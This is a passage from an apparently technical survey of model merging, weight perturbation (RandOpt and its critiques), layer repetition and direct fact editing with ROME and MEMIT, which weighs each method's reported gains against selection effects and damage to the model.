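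Minut and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the models on the main leaderboard for open-weight models were merges. An experiment called Automerger repeatedly picked two random models from the top 20, merged them and entered the result. Akiba and colleagues predicted that this would produce models that fit the leaderboard's tests and little else. Automerger's creator said its purpose was more to gather data about merging than to make better models.

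Akiba and colleagues first scored candidate merges on the training problems of GSM8K, the source of all their maths problems, but this failed because the parent models had trained on those problems. They switched to 1,069 translated test problems and kept 250 others for the final score. With 250 problems, a score of 52% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain a lead of 22 points over the best parent. Their recipe also had only six numbers, which left little room to overfit the 1,069 problems. Using separate settings for different groups of layers brought no notable improvement, which they blamed on the small number of problems.

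Their other reply is the result on the general Japanese suite, where the merge beat its Japanese parent by 4.4 points though the search didn't select for it. About half of that gain comes from the suite's maths test, and most of the rest comes from two question-answering tests. The merge did worse on three of the nine tests, most clearly on judging whether one sentence follows from another (65.7 against 72.1). This is decent evidence that the search didn't just fit its own test, but weaker evidence that the merge is a better model overall.

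Jiang and colleagues report scores on both the questions that guided the search and new ones, so readers can see how much of the gain carries over. In this experiment they merged ten specialist models of 1.5 billion weights each and ran a separate search for each test, using 200 questions to guide it (70 for MMLU-Pro). The table shows the gain over the base model in percentage points, with plain addition of task vectors in the last column.

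| Test | Search, selection questions | Search, fresh questions | Plain merge, fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.0 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 15.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 2.0 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 24.0 | 27.9 | 10.5 |
| NLGraph (problems about networks) | 26.0 | 25.3 | 0.2 |
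| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.0 | 1.6 | −3.6 |
| AbstainQA (declining to answer) | 4.5 | 2.0 | −4.1 |

On MMLU-Pro, the model found by the search answered 11 more of the 70 selection questions correctly than the base model did, but almost none of that gain carried over to fresh questions. On school maths and network problems the whole gain carried over, and plain merging fell far short of it. Across all eight tests, the average gain was 11.8 points on the selection questions and 9.3 on fresh ones. Selection therefore inflated the gains by about a quarter on average, and on some tests it accounted for nearly all of the apparent gain.

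The gains shrink when a single model has to do well on all eight tests at once, which is closer to what a successor would need. Jiang and colleagues report an average of 38.0% for the search, 36.4% for plain merging and 35.2% for the base model, but these averages include the selection questions. On the fresh questions alone, the averages are 35.5%, 34.7% and 32.7%, so the search beats plain merging by less than one point. With the larger specialists and a separate search for each test, EvoGM averaged 60.3%, far above plain merging (51.3%) but barely above the best single specialist (60.0%).

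To address doubts that the results were due to chance, EvoGM's developers repeated the small-model experiment four times and compared EvoGM with two other search methods. EvoGM beat them by an average of 2 and 3.5 points, and neither lead appears to be due to chance. This shows that EvoGM is a better search method, but not that searching offers much benefit to someone who wants one model for everything.

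### A language model that writes merging algorithms

All these searches adjust the settings of merging methods that people designed. In *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2024) had a language model write the merging methods itself. Their system, Self-Developing, comes closest so far to an AI improving a model by merging.

The programs were written by OpenChat 3.5, a chat model fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. Its prompt included an example merging program and described three other models with the same base, which specialised in mathematics (Abel again), code and science. OpenChat then wrote 3,000 programs, each meant to combine the three specialists' task vectors into one that could be added to OpenChat itself. Most did not run or were duplicates, which left between 100 and 300. The system used each of these to produce a merged model,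 which it scored on 100 GSM8K problems. It then fine-tuned OpenChat to prefer the top 3% of programs to the bottom 10%. The fine-tuned OpenChat wrote the programs for the next round, and there were three rounds in all.

On 1,220 other GSM8K problems, the best merge scored 76.1%, compared with 71.9% for the best result from ordinary task arithmetic and 70.1% for OpenChat alone. Selection may account for part of the lead, since Ishibashi and colleagues ran the 15 best programs on the final test and reported the three that did best there. But a score on that many problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so picking the best of 15 similar programs can't account for all four points.

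What the winning programs do is less impressive than the name suggests. The best one, which Ishibashi and colleagues call algorithm A, goes through the task vectors in order. It halves the running result each time and adds half of the *average* of the next vector's entries. For three specialists, this gives

$$\tau=\tfrac14\,\tau_1+\tfrac14\,\overline{\tau_2}+\tfrac12\,\overline{\tau_3},$$

where a bar means that an average replaces the individual changes. Fine-tuning moves weights up about as often as down, so those averages should be close to zero, and what remains is a quarter of the first specialist's task vector. In the prompt, the first specialist is Abel. Since the task vector here is Abel's weights minus OpenChat's, the merged model is about three parts OpenChat and one part Abel in the feed-forward layers, the only ones the programs changed.

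The next three programs look quite different but compute nearly the same thing. Two of them multiply one vector's entries by another's, and because the product of two tiny changes is far smaller than either, again only a quarter of the first vector is left. This would explain why the four programs' scores are within 0.1 points of one another. The language model had written several elaborate programs that approximately compute a weighted average of two models, one of the oldest merging methods.

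It still beat the human-designed methods, probably because of how Ishibashi and colleagues set those up. They tried task arithmetic with only three multipliers, 20%, 40% and 60%, for each specialist. All 27 combinations therefore included every specialist, which ruled out using a quarter of Abel and nothing of the others. A finer grid that included zero might have found that combination in a few dozen trials, without a language model.

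The same explanation fits the most striking result, which came from applying the finished programs to three new specialists without further search. The best merge scored 78.8%, while task arithmetic reached only 71.4%, even with ratios chosen for the new models. One of the new specialists, a biomedical model, solved none of the problems. Task arithmetic had to include at least 20% of that model's changes, but the programs could almost entirely ignore it. Their merge also beat the best of the new specialists, which scored 75.5%, so merging did bring some gain.

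The programs did worse on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Programs chosen for it raised OpenChat's score from 0.5% to 8.5%, the same as task arithmetic. With the new specialists, the best of these programs fell to 0.08%, and none of the 15 finalists scored above about 2.5%. A model that solves 70% of school problems should score above 0.5% on MATH, and the scoring accepted only exact matches, so many of these failures may come from how the model writes its answers. If so, the improvement may also come from a change in how it writes them. Ishibashi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics, because they lacked compute.

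Training the writer over three rounds also added little on GSM8K. The best merge scored 75.8% after the first round, 76.0% after the second and 76.1% after the third, an improvement of about four problems in 1,220. The writer did learn to produce a larger share of good programs, but the first round had already found nearly the best merge possible from these parents. Each round merged the same specialists into the original OpenChat, and the next writer was a fine-tuned version of the previous one, not the merged model that was better at mathematics.

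## Repeating layers and adding random noise to weights

Merging needs several trained models, but a single model can also be changed without training, by running some of its layers twice or by adding random noise to its weights. Both methods have raised test scores. It is disputed whether the altered network is a better model or the methods only get better answers out of abilities the model already had. Another round of improvement can build on the altered network only if it is a better model.

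### Running the same layers twice

A transformer block adds its result to each token's list of numbers, so the list that leaves block 7 has the same format as the one that entered block 5. It can go through blocks 5 to 7 again before moving on to block 8. Stacking relies on the same fact, but then trains the copied layers separately. Repeating the blocks without copying them leaves the weights and file size unchanged and only increases the compute per token.

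David Noel Ng's 2024 leaderboard entry repeats seven layers, which adds roughly 9% to the compute per token, since a model of that size typically has about 80 layers.

Ng hypothesizes that the early layers turn text into an abstract internal form, the middle layers do the reasoning, and the late layers turn the internal form back into text. If so, a second pass through the right middle layers would give the model more reasoning steps. Repeating a single layer didn't help, which fits his idea that a group of layers works only as a whole.

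To find the group, Ng scored candidate blocks on two short probes of 16 questions each, one in mathematics and one about the emotions of people in a conversation. An 80-layer network has 3,240 possible blocks of consecutive layers, and short probes make it practical to search them on home hardware, but the scores are very noisy. If all 3,240 variants had a true accuracy of 50% and their results were independent, the best would still get 14 or 15 of the 16 questions right by chance. The probe scores are therefore useful for choosing candidates but provide almost no evidence of a gain. Ng re-tested promising candidates on larger sets of questions, and the leaderboard provided a further check because its tests had not been used in the search.

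In March 2026 he tried a newer model with 27 billion weights. Repeating the best single block added 11 layers, which made the model 17% deeper, and raised both of his scores. Repeating more blocks raised the scores further, but each block helped less than the one before, while the compute per token kept rising steadily.

This is better evidence of an improved model than most of what follows, because one altered network answers each question once, with no voting. It is weaker evidence for Ng's theory, because Eyal and colleagues got their gains by repeating attention layers at the start of the network, where, on Ng's account, the model would still be reading the input. The two results don't contradict each other, since the models, the tests and the repeated parts all differ. But if repeating layers helps in such different places, the gains may have less to do with reasoning circuits than with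 how easily a small disturbance changes a model's scores. Adding random noise is the obvious way to test that, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what the layers do.

### How many noisy copies are better

People had long regarded guessing weights at random as hopeless. Gan and Isola quote a 2001 paper that said it "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm". They argue that pretraining changes this, and they measure the change with a quantity called solution density:

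$$\delta(m)=\Pr_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)}\big[\,s(\theta+\varepsilon)\ \ge\ s(\theta)+m\,\big]$$

Here θ is all the weights, ε is random noise added to each of them, σ is the typical size of the noise (0.005 in these measurements) and *s* is the score on some task. So δ(*m*) is the share of noisy copies that beat the original by at least *m*. For a model that scores 60%, if 50 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least 65%, δ at five points is 0.05.

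For the Qwen2.5 models, the density rises steadily with size. On GSM8K, the school maths test, the share of copies at least as good as the original rises from 0% at 0.5 billion weights to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rises from 8% to 60%.

These figures are less dramatic than they sound. If noise only moved the score randomly up or down, about half of the copies would still match or beat the original, so part of the rise must come from larger models tolerating noise that ruins small ones. The better evidence is that the share of copies that beat the original by a clear margin, such as five points, also grows with model size.

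The best copies differ from task to task. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on each of seven tasks and averaged the correlations between the rankings. Their measure of specialisation is one minus that average. It is near 0 if the same copies do well at everything and near 1 if success at one task doesn't predict success at another, and it too rises with model size. They conclude that the copies are specialists. But the rankings would also be uncorrelated if the differences between copies were mostly luck on each test, so the measure needs support from tests on fresh questions.

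In a toy experiment, adding noise helped only when pretraining had taught the network several behaviours to choose from. When a small network was pretrained to continue several kinds of curve, such as waves, straight lines and steps, its noisy copies continued the same curve in different ways, a few of them correctly. Without pretraining, none of the copies was any good. A network pretrained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, and noise did not improve it.

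### RandOpt against reinforcement learning

Gan and Isola turned this into a method, RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, adding noise with a typical size of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 to all the weights of each.
2. Have every copy answer the same 200 training problems.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Give each new question to all 50, and return the most common answer.

The search takes a million answers. At the maximum length of 1,024 tokens, a model with 7 billion weights would need

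$$2\times(7\times10^{9})\times10^{6}\times1{,}024\approx1.4\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP},$$

about 400 times less than the 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for pretraining at 20 tokens per weight. Developers often train models of this size on many more tokens than that, which makes the gap much wider. The copies don't have to wait for one another, so a smaller search with 2,000 of them took 3.2 minutes on 200 chips.

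They compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, using what they describe as equal training compute. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose training data is public, RandOpt did better on five of seven tasks. On Countdown it scored 85.0%, against 69.0% for the better of the two reinforcement-learning methods and 64.8% for the unaltered model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scored 73.7% against 63.5%. It did slightly worse at putting the sentences of a story in order and clearly worse at classifying chemical reactions, where it scored 43.0% against 51.0%.

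Several things make the comparison kinder to RandOpt than it looks:

- RandOpt answers every question 50 times, and the reinforcement-learning models answered once. When those models also voted 50 times on Countdown, they reached about 79%.
- The compute isn't quite equal. By the formulas and settings in the paper, PPO got about half of what RandOpt did. GRPO got somewhere between 0.8 and 6.5 times as much, depending on whether its batch of 1,024 counts answers or questions.
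- The reinforcement learning sometimes failed completely. Llama 3.1 8B began at 10.8% on Countdown and ended at about 10% with either method, while RandOpt took it to 63.6%. Evolution strategies, which also add noise to the weights but move the model step by step towards the better copies, reached 60.3%. The settings for reinforcement learning were probably bad for this model, and better ones might well have closed much of the gap.

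Some of the gain also comes from putting answers in the right format. On GSM8K, RandOpt raised the score of a model with 3 billion weights by about 31 points under strict marking. It gained 19.0 points on problems that the original model had solved but written up in the wrong format and 12.3 on problems the original had got wrong, and lost 0.7 on problems the original had got right. The 12.3-point gain is still large, but it includes whatever the voting contributed.

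### The same gains with frozen weights

Dufour and colleagues ran the released code and confirmed the gains. They then kept the scoring, the selection and the vote, and varied only what the noise was added to. Noise in a single block of the network recovered much of the gain on Countdown, and noise in one small component of the first block recovered at least 85% of it. Finally they left all the weights alone and added a random number to the score of each possible next token, so that the model writes the token with the highest total:

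$$\text{score}'_v=\text{score}_v+\sigma\,\varepsilon_v$$

Each member has its own list of random numbers ε, which stays the same for every token and every question. Adding 0.7 to a token's score roughly doubles its odds, so one member might always favour "so" over "therefore". The general method is called Perturb-Select-Vote, and RandOpt is the version that perturbs the weights.

The table gives their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in percent. "Averaged" is a single model made by averaging the weights of 50 selected noisy copies, and "plain voting" takes the most common of 50 answers randomly sampled from the unaltered model.

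| Task | Unaltered, one answer | Plain voting, 50 votes | RandOpt, 50 votes | Biased outputs, 50 votes | Averaged, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 38.0 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 36.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.3 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
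| ROCStories (ordering a story) | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 31.9 |

RandOpt chose from 5,000 candidates here, while the biased outputs and the averaged model came from 1,000. With 5,000 candidates each, the two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of the 28 combinations of four models and seven tasks. Biased outputs won three of the other six, all in mathematics, and lost three on non-mathematical tasks.

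The plain-voting column is the strongest evidence against the original interpretation. Gan and Isola got only 66.8% on Countdown when they tried plain voting with the same model, which made RandOpt's 85% seem to require altering the weights. Dufour and colleagues got 92% with plain voting, both in their own set-up and with the original prompts and scoring. The most likely reason for the difference is how much randomness each team allowed in the answers, because voting among 50 nearly identical answers has little effect.

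Voting works because a model's most common answer can be right even when most of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of attempts, and its wrong answers are spread over many different numbers. A single attempt will usually fail, but the right answer will almost always win a vote among 50 attempts. Voting gets better answers from the same model, but it takes 50 times the compute on every question.

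Selection also helps, mostly for weak models. A biased member keeps the same bias from one problem to the next, so its score on 200 problems partly predicts how it will do on another. This doesn't hold for ordinary random answers, because the randomness is new each time. On Countdown with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights, the unaltered model scored 12.5%, plain voting 24.9%, RandOpt 33.2% and biased outputs 40.4%.

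Selection can favor very shallow behavior, though. On the chemistry task, two of the Qwen models rose from 6.3% and 7.0% to exactly 31.9%, whether the noise was in the weights or the outputs. A model gets that score by giving the most common answer to every question. Selection based only on the score will keep members that do this.

### What happens when the winners become one model

Averaging the selected copies is a natural test of whether they share anything useful, because the average should keep what they have in common, as in a model soup. If all 50 noisy copies lay in a good direction from the original model, their average should lie in that direction too.

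The averaged model gains 1.8 points on Countdown, compared with 25 for the vote, and does slightly worse than the unaltered model on two of the maths tests. This is probably because averaging 50 independent noise vectors shrinks the noise to about a seventh of its size (1/√50 ≈ 0.14), which leaves the weights close to the original unless the vectors have something in common. Dufour and colleagues found that the selected vectors were no more alike than random ones, with the angle between two of them just as close to 90 degrees.

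Individually, the selected copies were unimpressive. The best copy for Countdown beat the original by 11 points on the 200 problems used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. In a separate check on 200 held-out problems, selected copies averaged 69.7%, random noisy copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. Selecting the top 50 of several thousand copies thus added only 0.3 points over choosing copies at random, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original's neighbourhood is full of experts on this task.

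One proposed explanation for why perturbing the weights works so much like perturbing the outputs is that noise this small mainly shifts the scores of the next tokens. A linear approximation of the network, which keeps only the first-order shift in those scores, reproduced 89.7% of the changes in token choice caused by noise of size 0.001. It reproduced only 47.2% when the noise was four times larger, so larger perturbations have effects that a simple shift doesn't capture.

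None of this rules out better models near the pretrained weights. The reply's language experiments stop at 7 billion weights, and in the original measurements, the density of better models was still rising at 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues tested an image model with nearly 7 billion weights, but that is a different kind of network and task. Adding noise to its weights raised accuracy by at most one point.

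In one experiment, Gan and Isola kept most of the gain in a single model. They had the 50 best copies write 25,000 solutions to 500 training problems, then fine-tuned the original model on the solutions to the harder problems. The fine-tuned model, which has 1.5 billion weights, scored 74.9% on GSM8K in one attempt, compared with 58.8% for the original and 76.4% for the 50 copies voting together. Fine-tuning took about 2% as much compute as the search.

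That is a better model, at least for school maths, but gradient training made it better, so the result doesn't show whether noise alone can improve a model. The noisy copies may not have been necessary either. Plain voting does about as well as RandOpt on strong models, so fine-tuning on the answers that won a vote among the unaltered model's own outputs might have worked too, but that comparison is missing.

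### Looking for one strong copy

A search guided by earlier results might find a copy worth keeping where random guessing doesn't. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* on Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. They drew 64 random directions in the space of weights and searched only mixtures of them, so a candidate is described by 64 proportions and one number for how far to move from the original, whatever the size of the model. After each test, a statistical model predicts the scores of untried candidates, along with its uncertainty, and the search tries the most promising one next.

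The table shows how a single copy did on fresh questions, in percent, with one answer per question.

| Task and model size | Unaltered model | Best of 1,000 random copies | Best of 200 guided copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5 billion | 0.4 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 12.2 | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | 15.5 | 18.9 | 19.7 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 43.8 | 44.0 | 43.9 |
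| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 61.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

Guided search matches random search with a fifth of the trials, and a single copy can be better than the original without voting. Where scores improved, the gains were a few points, and on MATH-500 both searches ended with lower scores than they started with. Several differences between the two searches are smaller than the variation from run to run.

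Searching harder doesn't help much, because 200 selection problems are too few to separate the best candidates from the luckiest. Cendra and colleagues tested all 200 candidates from one GSM8K run on fresh questions. Scores on the selection problems kept rising, from about 80% to 88%, while accuracy on the fresh questions stayed at about 68%. Using 1,000 selection problems instead of 200 raised the best of nine runs from 71.0% to 73.5%, at five times the compute per candidate. They report that a stronger search overfits more when the neighbourhood contains no better candidates.

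On Countdown with a 3-billion-weight model, one of the ten runs found a copy that scored 34.5% on fresh questions, compared with 15.5% for the original and 21.3% for the next best run. This is probably the best evidence so far that a much better single model can lie close to the pretrained one, but it is a single result that couldn't be reproduced, even by searching the same 64 directions again.

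The 34.5% score is still far below what voting achieves. A vote among the 20 best copies from that run scored 57.8%, and Dufour and colleagues got 56.1% on Countdown by plain voting with an unaltered model of the same size and family. Their set-up was slightly different, but not enough to explain the gap between 34.5% and 56.1%.

### Why a random change can help at all

Gröger and colleagues offer an explanation for the good copies that do exist. Their fixed shifts, which can stand in for much of fine-tuning, don't have to be exact. A trained shift kept at least 90% of its benefit when they scaled it to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its original strength, or turned it up to 34 degrees away from its trained direction. On this account, a noisy copy does better when the noise happens to push the model's activations into this region of strengths and directions, which happens more often when the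 region is wider.

They tested the idea with a small version of the random search, making 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models and keeping the best 20 per model. On GSM8K, 12 of the models had at least one selected copy that still beat the original on fresh questions, but on average only a fifth of the selected copies did. They also ran the search on nine behaviours whose regions they had already measured, such as returning the last word of the input or applying a made-up letter cipher. The search never found a copy that improved the behaviour in the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions, but it did in 17% of the quarter with the widest. This is the direction the idea predicts, though a wide region was usually not enough.

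This fits well with the frozen-weights experiments. A fixed shift in the last layer passes almost directly into the next-token scores, so it acts much like a fixed bias on the outputs. Both push a model towards something it can already do. The two papers disagree mainly over whether RandOpt's results come from the good copies in weight space, and the plain-voting scores are hard to explain away.

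The explanation also implies a limit on what adding noise can achieve. Gröger and colleagues repeated their experiment on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, a fixed shift already raised accuracy at classifying text from 57% to 86%. On science questions, no adaptation did better than always giving the most common answer until the model had trained on 105 billion tokens.

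Their test with 42 non-Latin writing systems distinguishes bringing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, ordinary lightweight fine-tuning could get the model to write in at least 40 of them, while a fixed shift managed only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. Gradient training could teach the model what it had not yet learned in pretraining, but a fixed shift could not. If noisy copies succeed by landing in the same regions as those shifts, a model must acquire an ability through training before any amount of random search can find it.

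## Editing chosen weights directly

Direct editing might avoid the limits of random search, because the editor chooses what the model should gain. Researchers can already rewrite single facts, such as which city a landmark is in, but they have had much less success with anything closer to a skill. It is unclear whether a better understanding of networks would change that.

### Finding the layer that holds a fact

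In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model several times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model normally completes with "Seattle".

1. The model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers save the list of numbers for every token after every layer.
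2. They add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. They run the noisy version again but put one of the saved lists back in its place. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that list carried the fact. They then repeat this step for each of the other lists.

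Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single list of activations, at the last token of the subject's name after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only what one component had added at that token, the feed-forward part recovered up to 6.6 points and attention up to 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

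Editing these layers works, but perhaps not because tracing found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared tracing results with editing success for individual facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. How strongly tracing pointed to a layer barely predicted how well editing that layer worked. This matters for the hope that understanding a network will let people rewrite it, because the best-known editing success doesn't clearly depend on the understanding that inspired it.

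### Changing one fact with ROME

The feed-forward part of a block has two weight matrices. The first turns a token's list of numbers into a longer list, the key. The second turns the key into another list, the value, which the block adds to the token's existing list. ROME, the editing method from the 2022 work on GPT-2 XL, changes only the second matrix in one layer.

It needs a key for the subject and a value for the new fact. To get the key, Meng and colleagues put the subject's name after 50 short random texts and average the keys that the model produces. To get the value, they use gradient descent to find a list that makes the model say "Paris" when they insert it at that point, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. This is a very small training run, but it adjusts one list of numbers and no weights. A formula then gives the new matrix:

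$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

*W* is the old matrix, *k*∗ and *v*∗ are the new key and value, and *C* records which combinations of inputs the matrix usually receives. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix stores two facts. The Statue of Liberty has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 0), which stands for New York. The Space Needle has the key (1, 1) and the value (1, 1), for Seattle. Multiplying each key by itself and adding up the results gives *C*:

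$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If Paris has the value (0, 3), the gap between the new value and the old one is (−1, 2). For the Space Needle's key, *C*⁻¹*k*∗ is (0, 1) and the denominator is 1, so

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

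The Space Needle's key now gives (0, 3), which is Paris, and the Statue of Liberty's key still gives (2, 0). The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single list, here the gap. Ignoring *C* would spread the gap evenly over both columns. The Space Needle would still move to Paris, but the Statue of Liberty's value would change from (2, 0) to (1.5, 1).

A 2 × 2 matrix has room for only two independent keys. If a third subject had the key (0, 1), the edit would change its value from (−1, 1) to (−2, 3). Real matrices have room for many more independent keys (each key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers), but they also store far more facts, and *C* is only an estimate from a sample of Wikipedia. Every edit therefore changes some other values, usually only a little.

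Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, because the model can't have learned those answers in pretraining. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and tested each one on its own. The edited model almost always ranked the new answer above the true one, and still did so 96.4% of the time when they reworded the prompt. On similar subjects that should not have changed, it ranked the right answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer taught the new fact just as well, but the score on similar subjects dropped to 40.4%.

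### Thousands of facts at once with MEMIT

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to write thousands together. If the columns of *K*₁ are the keys of the new facts and the columns of *R* are their gaps, MEMIT adds

$$\Delta=R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

to the matrix. *C*₀ plays the same role as *C* but includes a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. ROME insists that the new key gives exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts a compromise between old and new facts. In the small example, with *C*₀ equal to *C*, the Space Needle's value would become (0.5, 2), halfway between Seattle and Paris.

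MEMIT makes up for this by spreading the change over several layers, so no single matrix has to change much. Tracing on GPT-J pointed to the feed-forward parts of layers 3 to 8. The method calculates what each subject's list should be after layer 8, then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference. It measures what is still missing, changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of that, and so on until layer 8 supplies whatever is left. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the representative of its kind.

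Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 false facts into GPT-J with several methods, including MEND, which trains a separate network to predict the weight changes. The table gives percentages, except for the running time and the variety score, which drops when a model starts to repeat itself.

| Method | New answer preferred | Same, prompt reworded | Similar subjects still right | Variety of text | Time |
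|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 | 29 minutes |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618 | 98 seconds |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 | 12.3 hours |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 | 7.4 hours |

MEND had almost no effect, and ROME's three scores were about 50%, which is chance level for a choice between two answers. Only MEMIT both taught the model the facts and left it usable. It took about 15 times as long as fine-tuning, though a better implementation could reportedly run much of the work in parallel. So direct editing did not save compute here, but it did less damage to the model.

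They also used MEMIT to write 10,000 true facts into GPT-J. The model's accuracy on these facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, while its score on unrelated facts hardly changed (27.0% before, 26.6% after). By that count, the model gained about 7,000 facts in a few hours on one workstation, a real but narrow improvement.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

An edit stored under the Space Needle's key helps only when the model processes the words "Space Needle". A question about the landmarks of Paris produces a different key, so it doesn't retrieve the edit. Both groups acknowledge this limitation. To a model, "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" are separate facts, so each needs its own edit.

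Getting an edited model to apply the consequences of a changed fact is even harder. A person who learns that the Space Needle is in Paris can work out that it is in France and that visitors from Seattle will need a plane. MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark, tests edited models with questions that link a changed fact to another one. Models that recalled the new fact usually failed these questions. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists such questions among the more complex problems researchers are working on.

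Where an edit does spread, the model may generate false details. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL produced text describing him as a physician who had worked with Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The text fits the edit quite well, but none of it is true. Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that a successfully edited model will produce plausible new claims that are probably false.

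### Damage from many edits

New facts arrive over time, so a model that relies on editing would need a long series of edits, each starting from weights that the previous ones have already disturbed. In the small example, a second edit to the subject with the key (0, 1) would shift the Space Needle's value by half of the new gap, because *C* describes only what the matrix stored originally and does not protect the move to Paris.

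*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tests GPT-J over up to 2,000 edits, made one at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model became steadily less reliable on facts about subjects similar to the edited ones. It forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT, though individual MEMIT edits succeeded less often.

Repeated editing also harms a model's general ability. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, edited Llama 2 7B with several methods and tested it on general knowledge, school maths, reasoning and reading. Most methods did little harm below 20 edits. Beyond that, performance fell quickly with some methods but held up for hundreds of edits with others. After 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET (a relative of MEMIT), the models answered every prompt with an empty string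 or random characters. All the abilities declined about equally, and the models also became worse at handling harmful prompts. With ROME, larger models declined more slowly.

In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how much the edited weights grow, to help explain why repeated edits damage a model. In GPT-2 XL, the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the edited layer grew by 317% over a series of edits with ROME and by 61% with MEMIT, while fine-tuning never changed it by more than 0.27%. They argue that each edit adds noise along with the fact, and that the noise builds up until the layer no longer performs its original function. Their method limits each edit to the few dimensions that matter most for the new fact. It preserves over 70% of the model's general abilities, so the loss can still be large.

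### Repairs: null spaces, rotations and running totals

Most repairs are meant to limit what else an edit changes. AlphaEdit, from 2025, allows changes only in the null space of the keys that the model already uses, so the values for those keys stay the same. In the small example, adding any multiple of the gap to the second column can't affect the Statue of Liberty, because its key has a zero there. A real model uses nearly every direction at least slightly, so the method needs a rule for which ones count as unused.

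In *O-Edit*, Cai and Cao (2024) make each edit change the output in a direction at right angles to the changes from earlier edits and to the directions in which further training on Wikipedia would push the weights. They say this is enough for thousands of edits. When they tested ROME on Mistral 7B without such a constraint, the model still gave the new answer for 72% of the edited facts after 200 edits, but for only 30% after 500.

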